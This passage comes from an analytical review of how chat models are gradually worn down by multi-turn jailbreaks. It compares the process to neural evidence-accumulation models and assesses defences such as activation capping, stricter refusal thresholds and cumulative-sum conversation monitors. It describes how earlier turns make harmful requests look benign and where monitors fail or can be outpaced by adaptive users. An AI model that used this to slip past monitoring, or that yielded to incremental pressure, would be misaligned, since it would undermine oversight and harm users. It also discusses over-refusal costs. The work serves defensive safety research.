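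Resets also delete evidence that was protecting the user. A new session doesn't include the model's earlier refusals or a remark the user made about self-harm an hour before. Starting again sets back someone who is gradually getting a model to comply, but when the user is in a crisis, it may remove the only information that would have led the model to respond cautiously.

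## Threshold: whether unsafe behavior arrives gradually or suddenly

A diffusion model predicts that behavior changes only when the total evidence reaches a threshold, whether or not earlier evidence fades. Researchers use "threshold" for at least three different things, and a conversation can pass one without passing the others.

In the diffusion model, the threshold ends the decision. The person responds, and evidence that arrives later has no effect. The brain may have a separate mechanism for ending decisions. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and the superior colliculus while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. LIP activity built up noisily as a decision formed, and bursts in the colliculus seemed to end it. When the researchers inactivated the colliculus on one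 side with a drug, the fitted threshold for one of the two choices rose by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after saline. This result supports a selective effect on the threshold, but imperfectly, because the drug also shifted the drift rate.

The second meaning is the point where the log-odds are zero, such as the crossover N* in the belief model. The process doesn't stop at this point. The probability of the unsafe reply is 45% at log-odds of −0.2 and 55% at 0.2. How sharply behavior changes around this point depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. For a choice between two tokens, the software divides the log-odds by the temperature. If the log-odds rise from −0.5 to 0.5, the probability rises from 38% to 62% at a temperature of 1, but from 0.7% to 99.3% at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the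 likelier token, so a tiny change in log-odds can turn consistent refusal into consistent compliance.

The third kind of threshold is the evaluator's cutoff, which is part of the test rather than the model. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is a set of about 4,000 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. Judge models rate every reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest rating becomes the dialogue's score. Longer dialogues therefore tend to score lower even if the model behaves the same throughout, just as any-turn failure rates rise with the number of turns. A cutoff can also make a gradual decline look sudden, because the label changes from safe to unsafe at a single turn even if replies get only slightly worse at each one.

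### Complying once and complying again

A chat model has no known mechanism that commits it to a decision for the rest of a conversation. It processes the transcript again at each turn and can refuse after it has complied. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026), monkeys first signaled that they had decided and only later signaled what they had decided. A chat model does not signal that it has decided.

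Earlier compliance may still make later compliance more likely. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling the Irrational Agent*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, had 13 models choose between refusing and complying for 50 turns, with feedback after each choice. The researchers varied the size of the reward and the wording and framing of the feedback. They then fitted a learning model whose choice rule amounts to

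log-odds of complying = β(V + θ + λc).

V is the model's learned value of complying minus its learned value of refusing. θ is a general inclination to comply, and β sets how strongly values determine choices. The last term is inertia, where c is 1 if the model complied on the previous turn and −1 if it refused. Complying rather than refusing on the previous turn therefore raises the log-odds of complying by 2βλ. With β = 3, λ = 0.5 and everything else evenly balanced, the probability of complying would be 82% after compliance and 18% after refusal, and runs of compliance would average about 5.5 turns.

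The learning model fitted best when it included inertia, general inclination and separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. Language models with high inertia tended to stay compliant once they had complied. DeepSeek-R1, one of these, failed within five turns, while a Gemini model failed and then recovered. Yang and colleagues saw such recoveries only when they measured compliance over five turns at a time, because cumulative compliance hid them. Inertia also helps models keep refusing. In the baseline scenario, which lacked the added pressure, the models were almost immune over all 50 turns.

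A large λ does not by itself show that complying makes a model more likely to comply again. If one conversation makes a model more likely to comply throughout than another does, it will contain long runs of compliance even if no choice affects the next. The experiment also used a temperature of zero, at which a model facing nearly the same situation twice will usually make the same choice. A direct test would replace an earlier compliant reply with a refusal, keep the user's messages the same and see whether the next reply changes. Forcing a choice between two options also leaves out the partial answers that many models now give.

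Agents also move in both directions in ordinary tasks. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend suppliers under an environmental rule that made purchases more expensive. Pressure from a simulated employee could get agents that had followed the rule to break it, and agents that had broken it to return to following it.

### Fifty-one replies under pressure

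Most tests of multi-turn manipulation stop at the first unsafe reply, so they cannot detect whether a model goes back to refusing. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) continued conversations past that point. A second copy of each model played a persistent user with a fixed harmful aim, and a safety classifier labeled every reply. In short conversations, each side produced two alternatives at every step, and the researchers followed all the resulting branches. They sampled single paths for long conversations. The table shows the share of safe replies.

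| Model | Subject of request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

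Most of the decline in safety came early. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the log-odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 2.4 over the first five steps and by only 0.8 over the next 45. A leak or a shrinking drift rate would produce this flattening, but so could sudden switches to unsafe behavior.

Some conversations must have recovered after becoming unsafe, or else conversations differed a lot in how easily they failed. If none recovered and all were equally likely to fail, the drop from 90% to 46% over five replies would imply a 13% chance of becoming unsafe at each reply. Almost no conversation would then still be safe 45 replies later, but 28% of replies at that point were safe. A 16% chance of switching to unsafe at each reply and a 6% chance of switching back would reproduce all three figures for this model without any accumulation. However, safety would then level off after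 about fifteen replies, and Salmani and Lewis report that it kept declining toward the end.

They also found that the simulated user's messages generally became safer over time while the replies became less safe, which suggests that replies depended on the history as well as the latest message. They caution that a message the classifier labels safe may still pursue the harmful aim by referring back to earlier turns. They tested only two requests, and simulated users may not behave consistently throughout a conversation. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured how strongly the activations at layer 11 pointed in a direction associated with the user's role in 100 simulated conversations of 20 to 40 messages, and found that this measure fell as the conversations went on.

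### Why average curves mislead

Ten conversations could each switch once from safe to unsafe and stay there, the first at turn 1, the second at turn 2, and so on up to turn 10. The share of unsafe conversations would then rise steadily from 10% at turn 1 to 100% at turn 10, even though each conversation changed suddenly. The expected share would be the same at every turn if all ten changed gradually, with the probability of an unsafe reply starting at 10% and rising by ten percentage points per turn.

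Looking at one reply from each conversation does little to distinguish a sudden switch from a gradual change. At turn 5, five of the switching conversations give unsafe replies. Each of the ten gradual conversations has a 50% probability of giving one, so about five of their replies are unsafe too. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can generate the reply to the same transcript twenty times. All twenty replies would be unsafe in a conversation that has switched, none in one that hasn't, and about ten in a gradual conversation. Nobody can return a brain to the same state twenty times, but this is easy with an open-weight chat model. The replies need to be sampled at an ordinary temperature, because at zero they would normally be identical.

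Lining up conversations by their first unsafe reply makes a constant risk look like a sudden jump. If a model has a 30% chance of an unsafe reply at every turn, the average rate across the lined-up conversations is 0% just before the first unsafe reply, 100% at that reply and 30% afterwards. The jump comes entirely from the researcher's choice to line up the conversations at that reply.

Reports of sudden change therefore have to specify what changed. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports abrupt transitions in models that seem robust when tested on isolated requests. *Cognitive Behavior Modeling via Activation Steering* (Kuang, Ismail and colleagues) describes tipping points at which a small change in steering strength flips a model's behavior. In the belief model, steering moves the log-odds steadily and the sigmoid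 turns this into a steep change in probability, so behavior can change suddenly without a sudden change in the log-odds.

### Ramps and steps in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued over the same problem with averages for a decade. During decisions about moving dots, the average firing rate of many LIP neurons climbs or falls steadily, and many researchers had taken this as a sign of accumulating evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 such neurons, one in which the firing rate followed a diffusion process up to a bound and one in which it jumped once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better. It also better predicted how much the responses varied from trial to trial, which averaging hides.

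Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in a *Comment* on that paper, argued that the comparison was unfair because the step could happen at any time, whereas the diffusion process had to start at a fixed time, and the monkey had probably used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence in trials lasting 500 to 1,000. They added that the method sometimes favored steps in data simulated from a diffusion process. In a different task, monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, and LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts with each one. Later shapes did not lose their effect, as they should have if the neurons had already stepped on many trials. Latimer and colleagues, in their *Response to Comment* (2016), replied that they had claimed only that steps gave a better statistical description of most of the neurons they recorded.

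Recording many neurons at once has since provided evidence that single-neuron recordings could not. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously and combined their activity into one signal for each decision. The signals wandered and spread apart over time, and their values at different moments were correlated about as strongly as diffusion predicts. This is good evidence for gradual accumulation in LIP.

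A decision may still include a sudden change. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of rats that were judging whether more clicks came from the left or the right. At first the clicks drove the neural activity. Then the activity quickly changed direction and developed independently of the clicks, and later clicks no longer affected the choice. A single model of this sequence reproduced both neurons whose activity changes gradually and neurons whose activity changes abruptly.

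Even single-trial data can be hard to classify. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* found that a ramp best fitted about half of its trials and a step the other half, and had to use other evidence to decide between the two. For chat models, the equivalent of a single-trial recording is a measurement of internal activations within one conversation, and a few such measurements exist.

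### Movement along the Assistant Axis

Chat models normally write as a helpful assistant, but they can adopt other personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that tracks how far a model is from its default persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions both as the default assistant and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles. A reply's position is the projection of its activations onto this axis at a middle layer, averaged over its tokens. A high value means the model is close to its default persona.

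Language models playing users then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each tested model on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default when helping with coding and writing. In conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI philosophically, their average position moved steadily away from it. This happened in all three tested models and with three models playing the user.

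That looks like accumulation, but another result counts against the simplest version, in which each message adds an amount to a running total. If that version were right, the content of the latest message should predict how far the position changes from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues found that it predicted the position itself well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but the change poorly (R² of 0.10). This is closer to a leaky total with a leak of 100%, where only the latest turn counts.

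The low figure for the change is easy to explain without accumulation. If the latest message fully determined the position, and the positions produced by successive messages correlated at 0.8 because people tend to stay on a subject, the latest message would explain only 10% of the variation in the change. The steady movement away from the default could mean that the users' messages became steadily more emotional or philosophical. The researchers note, however, that each message depends on the conversation before it, so its content reflects some of that history. Separating the effect of the message from that of the history would require an experiment that gives the same message after different histories.

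Distance from the default persona also correlates only moderately with harm. In a second experiment, a first turn put the model in one of the 275 roles and a second turn asked one of 440 harmful questions. The position at the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harm. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, and the demon gave more harmful replies. So the axis measures something that makes harm possible, but not the log-odds of harm. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, and explicitly not as the one true direction for the assistant persona.

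In one conversation, the first message cast Qwen 3 32B as a dealer in inside information. Its position dropped, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and the position returned to the normal range. When the user next asked a harmful question, the model refused in half of the repeated runs. This partial return from compliance to refusal would be impossible if the threshold were absorbing.

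The axis may also mean something different when the model is reading the user's message. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) held the model near the assistant end only while it was writing. The readings on its replies stayed there, but the readings on the user's messages barely changed. The paper suggests that the axis represents the user during those messages. If so, an average over the whole transcript would mix two quantities.

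### Pressure toward harm, or failure to recognize it

Failures late in a conversation may come from accumulated pressure, or the model may never represent the final request as harmful. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied five conversations in which multi-turn manipulation had succeeded. They measured the internal representations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 31 and those of a version with "circuit breakers" at layer 20. Circuit-breaker training changes how a model internally represents harmful text so that it stops producing such text.

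The researchers first trained a small classifier, or probe, to distinguish the activations of harmful replies from those of harmless ones in single-turn exchanges. The probe classified more than 99% of new examples correctly. They then took the final harmful reply from each conversation and, without changing its wording, had the model process it after varying numbers of the preceding turns. The probe classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful as more turns were included, and with the full conversation it classified most of the reply as harmless. For all but one of the requests, the largest drop came with the first added turn.

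This helps explain why the circuit breakers did poorly. They respond to harmful representations, so they have little to respond to when a representation looks harmless. In earlier work, they had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn manipulation to 3.8%, but 54.2% of automated multi-turn attempts succeeded against them.

Evidence here means anything that raises the odds of unsafe behavior, so it includes turns that make a harmful request look benign. If these turns keep the model from recognizing the harm, improving how it interprets the request in context is a better remedy than raising the threshold, which should help when the model recognizes the harm but complies under pressure.

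All five conversations succeeded in moving the model, so the result lacks a comparison with conversations that failed. The probe was trained on single-turn exchanges and may not reliably classify text that follows a long history. A control with an unrelated history of the same length would show whether any added text moves the activations toward the benign side. The drop at the first added turn also looks more like a change of context than pressure building.

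When Bullwinkel and colleagues presented the same history as one message from the user, the probe's results were nearly identical. It therefore seemed not to matter whether the model had written the earlier replies, and their compliant content could affect later replies either way. This is some evidence against the idea that inertia comes from the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it wrote before.

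*ALTSTEER* (2026) tested a much milder history, placing a harmless exchange on a related subject before a harmful request. An internal signal associated with refusal was active for 93.0% of the harmful requests when they stood alone and for 89.5% after the exchange. One harmless exchange is evidently not enough to suppress this signal for most harmful requests.

### What activation capping limits

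Lu and colleagues also used their axis for a defense called activation capping, which keeps the activations from moving too far from the default persona. Let h be the activations at one layer, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The software computes ⟨h, v⟩, the current position along the axis. If the position is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the software adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. With τ = 5, a position of 7 stays at 7 and a position of 2 becomes 5. The part of the activations perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

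The researchers chose τ from the positions of 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and some in other roles. The 25th percentile best balanced safety and ability, and they describe it as close to the default assistant's average. Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token.

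Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain them. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the models studied, so many would still succeed with it. Scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, which probably makes the trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

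Capping seems closer to putting a ceiling on the evidence than to raising the threshold, if movement away from the default persona counts as evidence toward unsafe behavior. In the earlier example, without noise or fading, the threshold is 4 and each turn adds 0.5. Raising the threshold to 8 only delays failure from turn 8 to turn 16, while a ceiling of 3 prevents it however long the user continues. A ceiling of 5 does not delay failure, but it makes recovery easier. A reminder worth −2 at turn 20 lowers the total from 5 to 3, which is below the threshold of 4. Without the ceiling, the total would fall only from 10 to 8.

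In this simple picture, a cap stops either every failure or none. Capping stopped about 60% of failures, so either different requests have different thresholds or much of the evidence lies in directions that the cap does not limit. The difference between the angel and the demon supports the second explanation, though both are probably true.

Capping also differs from ordinary activation steering, which adds the same amount to every state and so acts like a change of starting point. A cap does nothing to a reply that is already near the default, which may be why it reduces ability so little. Researchers would need long conversations to distinguish a ceiling from a higher threshold by behavior alone. With a higher threshold, enough pressure eventually causes failure, while with a ceiling the failure rate should level off. The evidence from long conversations so far is a few cases that Lu and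 colleagues replayed with the same user messages. In these, the capped models stopped endorsing a user's delusions and encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people.

### Stricter refusal and its cost

The most direct way to raise the threshold is to require stronger grounds before a model answers a doubtful request. Harmless requests have to meet the same requirement, so the model also refuses more of them.

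The size of this cost depends on how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request. Suppose the model scores each request for how harmless it looks and answers when the score exceeds the threshold. Scores have a standard deviation of 1, and harmless requests average 2. The figures in the table are illustrative, and current models do far better on both measures.

| Average score of harmful requests | Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
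|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 50% |
| −1 | 1 | 2.3% | 16% |

In the third row, the conversation has made harmful requests look more benign, as seemed to happen in the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Raising the threshold can bring the failure rate back to 16%, but the model then refuses half of all harmless requests. In the last row, the model recognizes harm better, which lowers the failure rate as much as the stricter threshold in the second row without increasing mistaken refusals.

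Where the threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should answer only when the odds that the request is harmless are better than 99 to 1, which is a log-odds of 4.6. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the log-odds threshold is zero. A single threshold for all subjects is therefore hard to justify, because a mistaken answer about weapons can do much more damage than a rude joke. Developers can also reduce the harm of mistaken refusals, for instance by having the model give the partial answers that OpenAI calls safe completions. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the assistant end of the axis, most replies that would have been harmful became harmless answers, and refusals rose only slightly in some models.

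Little is known about how much harm strictness does late in a conversation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard test sets for mistaken refusals, which collect requests that look unsafe but aren't, all present a single request with no history. None of them measures how one refusal affects the response to the next request. If refusal has inertia, as compliance seems to, a mistaken refusal at turn 3 would make another at turn 4 more likely. A stricter threshold could then do more harm in a long conversation than a single-turn test suggests, including to people who ask a harmless question just after the model has misread them.

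## Monitors that add up suspicion across turns

Developers can also use a separate program to monitor the conversation. The program gives each turn a suspicion score, adds up the scores and intervenes when the total is too high. Unlike activation capping, this leaves the model and its activations unchanged. The monitor accumulates evidence by design, regardless of what happens inside the model, and its developers choose its starting point, memory and threshold. The threshold that triggers the monitor is separate from the threshold at which the model fails.

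### Wald's test as a monitor

The sequential probability ratio test of Wald could serve as a monitor without much change. The two hypotheses would be that the conversation is ordinary and that the user is attempting manipulation. Each turn adds its log-likelihood ratio to the running total, and the monitor raises an alarm at the upper limit and clears the conversation at the lower one. If α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and β the acceptable probability of a miss, the limits are approximately

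upper = log((1 − β)/α) and lower = log(β/(1 − α)).

If the monitor is allowed false alarms in 1% of ordinary conversations and misses in 10% of manipulative ones, it flags a conversation when the total reaches 4.5 and clears it at −2.3. Flagging a user therefore takes more evidence than clearing one. If manipulative turns add an average of 0.6, the monitor takes a little over six turns, on average, to decide.

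*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses the same two limits to decide when to stop a debate among language models. A judge model scores the agreement after each round, and the debate ends once the total reaches either the limit for convergence or the limit for non-convergence. Like Wald's test, the method assumes that the scores are independent once we know which hypothesis is true.

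Wald's test also assumes that the same hypothesis holds from the first observation to the last. But a user may talk about ordinary matters for ten turns and only then begin to manipulate the model. By that time, the monitor may have cleared the conversation and stopped checking it. If it keeps counting instead, the ordinary turns delay the alarm. Suppose each one lowers the total by 0.6, so that the total is −6 after ten turns. If each manipulative turn then adds 0.6, it takes 15 of them to reach an alarm level of 3, instead of the five it would take from zero.

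### The cumulative-sum rule

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Observations switch from one distribution to another at an unknown time, and a rule must report the switch quickly while rarely raising false alarms. The statistician E. S. Page published the standard solution in 1954, for inspecting factory output:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + score − baseline).

The total G starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when G reaches the alarm level. Subtracting the baseline gives the net score, which should be zero or less for ordinary turns. The reset at zero prevents low scores in earlier turns from offsetting later high ones, so a change at turn 11 is as easy to detect as one at turn 1. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that G is the largest total possible from starting the count at any turn so far. The rule therefore tests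 every possible starting turn at once.

If each turn has a net score of 0.6 and the alarm level is 3, the total reaches the alarm level at turn 5. If the manipulation starts at turn 11, the alarm comes at turn 15. A single turn with a net score of 2 raises no alarm, and if the following turns each score −0.6, the total is back at zero four turns later. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the rule because it responds to sustained changes and ignores brief spikes. The last reset to zero before the alarm gives an estimate of when the change began.

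When ordinary turns have an average net score of zero, the total has no systematic rise, but noise can still carry it up to the alarm level because the reset stops it from falling equally far. With a standard deviation of 1 per turn, the total reaches 3 after about 17 turns on average. If the average net score is −0.6, this takes about 200 turns. The baseline should therefore be somewhat above the average score of ordinary turns. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for ordinary and manipulative turns, the best baseline is halfway between the two averages.

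Engineers describe such rules by their average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. According to documentation from SAS, a statistical software company, the average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. With the cumulative-sum rule, noise will cause a false alarm in any conversation that goes on long enough.

A total without resets can avoid this. If each score is a true log-likelihood ratio, the exponential of the total is an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives an upper bound of α on the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α under the ordinary hypothesis. Since log 20 is about 3, an alarm level of 3 would cause a false alarm in at most 5% of ordinary conversations, however long they last. However, without resets, the monitor responds slowly when the manipulation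 starts late.

### The race between alarm and failure

A monitor prevents harm only if its alarm comes before the first unsafe reply. If the monitor reads each message before the model answers, an alarm on the same turn as that reply is still in time. In the earlier example, the model's threshold was 4 and its evidence rose by 0.5 per turn, so without noise the model fails at turn 8. An alarm at turn 5 comes three turns before the failure.

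When the model's evidence has noise of 1 per turn, some conversations fail much sooner. The table compares alarm levels for manipulation that starts at turn 1 and has a steady net score of 0.6. The false-alarm figures assume that harmless turns have an average net score of −0.6 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Alarm level | Turn of alarm | Conversations that fail first | Harmless turns per false alarm |
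|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | under 0.1% | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 55 |
| 3 | 5 | 17% | 200 |
| 4 | 7 | 38% | 670 |

Lowering the alarm level from 3 to 2 halves the share of conversations that fail before the alarm, but makes false alarms more than three times as frequent. The chance of a false alarm in a harmless twenty-turn conversation rises from just under 10% to more than 25%. Noise in the monitor's scores for manipulative turns would delay some alarms, so more conversations would fail before the alarm.

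Even if a monitor's alarm comes before the model's failure on average, it can come too late or not at all in a particular conversation. If the monitor and the model mistake the same harmful conversations for harmless ones, the alarm will be missing in the conversations where the model fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that earlier turns could make a harmful reply look harmless in a model's internal representations. A monitor that reads those representations might make the same mistake, while one that uses a different model might not.

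### SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) applied the cumulative-sum rule to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B. Before each reply, the monitor takes the model's activations at layer 19 and compresses them from 3,584 numbers to 69, five of which measure directions associated with refusal. A small network turns these 69 into a risk score between 0 and 1. The monitor converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and uses the result to update the running total.

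If the total is just below the alarm level, another small network simulates the next three turns eight times with messages from manipulative conversations and eight times with messages from harmless ones. A large difference between the simulated totals indicates that the model is vulnerable, and the monitor raises the alarm early.

The system was tested on three collections of manipulative conversations. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic and of similar length. The lead is the turn number of the first harmful reply minus the turn number of the alarm.

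| Collection | Manipulative conversations | Detected | Average lead (turns) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | about 30,700 | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | about 4,000 | 91.8% | 1.20 | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | about 1,700 | 89.7% | 1.06 | 8.0% |

Five tested classifiers that judge each turn separately had negative average leads, meaning they typically reacted after the harmful reply. But the lead depends heavily on how failure is defined. The table counts a reply as harmful when at least two of three classifiers flag it. On XGuard-Train, where conversations average about five turns, requiring all three raises SafeDream's average lead to 1.54 turns, while requiring only one makes it a delay of 1.53 turns. Under each definition, SafeDream still had the best lead of the methods compared. An average lead also doesn't show in what share of conversations the alarm came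 before the harmful reply.

Removing the cumulative sum raised detection on XGuard-Train from 88.7% to 93.8% and the lead from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but it also raised false alarms from 7.9% to 13.8%. So the sum made the monitor raise fewer alarms and raise them later, much as a higher alarm threshold would. Because the two versions had different false-alarm rates, this comparison cannot show whether adding up scores is better than using a stricter rule for single turns.

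Matching the lengths of harmful and harmless conversations was important because a running total has more chances to reach the alarm level in a long conversation. If the harmful conversations in a test are longer, a monitor can look accurate for that reason alone. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports this problem in its own evaluation and introduces a benchmark that varies length independently of harm.

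SafeDream's false-alarm rates probably apply only to short conversations. Its baseline is the average score for harmless conversations, so their net scores average zero. Noise alone would then push many long conversations to the alarm level. Even the measured XGuard-Train rates would produce about 89 false alarms for each correct one if one conversation in a thousand were manipulative in ordinary use. Such an alarm would hardly justify ending a conversation, but a developer could use it to trigger a slower, more careful check.

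### When turns carry no signal or the user adapts

Among rules with equally rare false alarms, the cumulative-sum rule has the shortest average delay in the worst case. This result is similar to Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem for the sequential test. Both assume that the scores are independent and that their distributions under the two hypotheses are known and different.

Adding up scores can strengthen a weak signal, but if manipulative turns receive the same scores as ordinary ones, there is no signal to strengthen and the total won't tend to rise, however long the conversation lasts. A weak signal may also trigger the alarm too late. With a net score of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the alarm in the worked example would come at turn 10, two turns after the model fails.

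Early signals can be weak. *PsychoPass* (2026) used geometric features of 2,926 six-turn conversations to predict which manipulation attempts would succeed. From the first four turns, the AUROC was about 0.65, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attempt ranked above a randomly chosen failed one about 65% of the time. A defense based on the content of the messages fell to about chance, which is 50%. Yan and colleagues likewise found that a version of their system that processed each turn separately had an AUROC of only 0.517 for telling manipulative conversations from harmless ones.

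A user who adapts to the model's replies also breaks the theorem's assumptions. The theorem describes a process that changes once and then keeps producing observations from the same new distribution, but an adapting user follows no fixed distribution, and the scores are not independent. The rule can still be useful, but the theorem no longer shows that it is the best one or how long it will take to react. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audited a cumulative monitor and found that it missed most conversations that ended unsafely.

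### Judging the conversation as a whole

One remedy is to score each turn in the context of the whole conversation. But the scores then overlap, because a worrying remark at turn 3 also affects the scores at turns 4 and 5. Adding the scores counts that remark several times, so the total overstates the evidence. SafeDream's scores probably overlap too, since the model's hidden states depend on all the earlier text.

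The THRD system, which Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, introduced in June, avoids a running sum. Language models act as judges and supply three inputs: a risk rating from 1 to 5 for the current message, a verdict on whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and a verdict on whether the model's last reply might help someone cause harm. The score is

current rating + weight × (combined verdicts from the previous turn),

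where the weight falls from 1 to 0 as the current rating rises from 1 to 5. The verdicts therefore matter most when the current message looks innocent. The system adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three successive turns. A score of up to 2 leads to a normal reply, a score between 2 and 3.5 to a cautious one, and a higher score to a refusal.

Once THRD has refused a request, it refuses everything else in the conversation, so unlike a chat model, it has a threshold that ends the process. Without this rule, one kind of manipulation succeeded against Llama-3-8B 5.2% of the time, up from 1.6%. Omitting the verdict on the conversation raised the rate to 26.1%.

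Ma and colleagues tested the full THRD system on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two kinds of automated multi-turn manipulation. These succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without a defense and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with THRD. THRD refused at turn 1 in 18.0% of the manipulative conversations with Qwen and 29.1% of those with Llama, and had refused by turn 3 in nearly all of them. The researchers do not report when the undefended model would have failed in the same conversations, so it is unknown how many turns before that failure THRD refused.

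The researchers measured THRD's false alarms using harmless requests that look unsafe. Refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama. False alarms depended heavily on the threshold, falling from nearly 100% at a threshold of 1 to below 20% at 2. These tests use single requests, so they don't measure the main drawback of THRD's permanent refusal, which is that one mistake ends the useful part of a conversation. THRD also takes about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on the researchers' hardware.

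The order of earlier turns had little effect on THRD. Shuffling the history before the judge read it raised the success rate of one kind of manipulation from 0.7% to 1.3% for Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% for Llama. But shuffling the turns reduced SafeDream's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633. A judge that reads the text can recognize what a conversation is about in any order, while SafeDream's network learns how hidden states change from one turn to the next.

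A trained classifier can also read the conversation directly. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents one that encodes each turn separately and then compares all the turns with one another. In a test on 14,038 conversations, it detected 92.1% of the manipulative ones, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct. It had each complete conversation, so these figures do not show how early it could have raised an alarm. *SpecGuard* (2026) instead raises an alarm when a sequence of turns matches a forbidden pattern that developers defined in advance.

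The quality of the scores may matter more than the rule for combining them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential tests with a simple monitor that raises an alarm as soon as any score crosses a fixed level. On multi-turn conversations, one of the sequential tests detected the most unsafe cases, but the simple monitor raised its alarms earlier. All the monitors used scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and detection stayed below 80%. On single-turn exchanges, using a classifier trained for that specific data, detection was close to 100%.

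### What Conf-Guard guarantees

The optimality theorems require known score distributions. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't require knowing them. Its method works with any score for which low values indicate danger, and halts the conversation the first time the score falls to or below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, the scores combine the output of an existing safety classifier with a measure of how unusual the turn is compared with harmless ones. Most of these scores depend only on the current turn, so a monitor using them has a leak of 100% in the accumulation model.

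Developers set the level using a collection of manipulative conversations, each marked with the last turn at which halting would still be in time. They choose the least strict level that would have halted enough of these conversations by the marked turn. With 99 conversations and a target of 90%, enough means at least 90. By the theorem, a new manipulative conversation then has at least a 90% chance of being halted in time.

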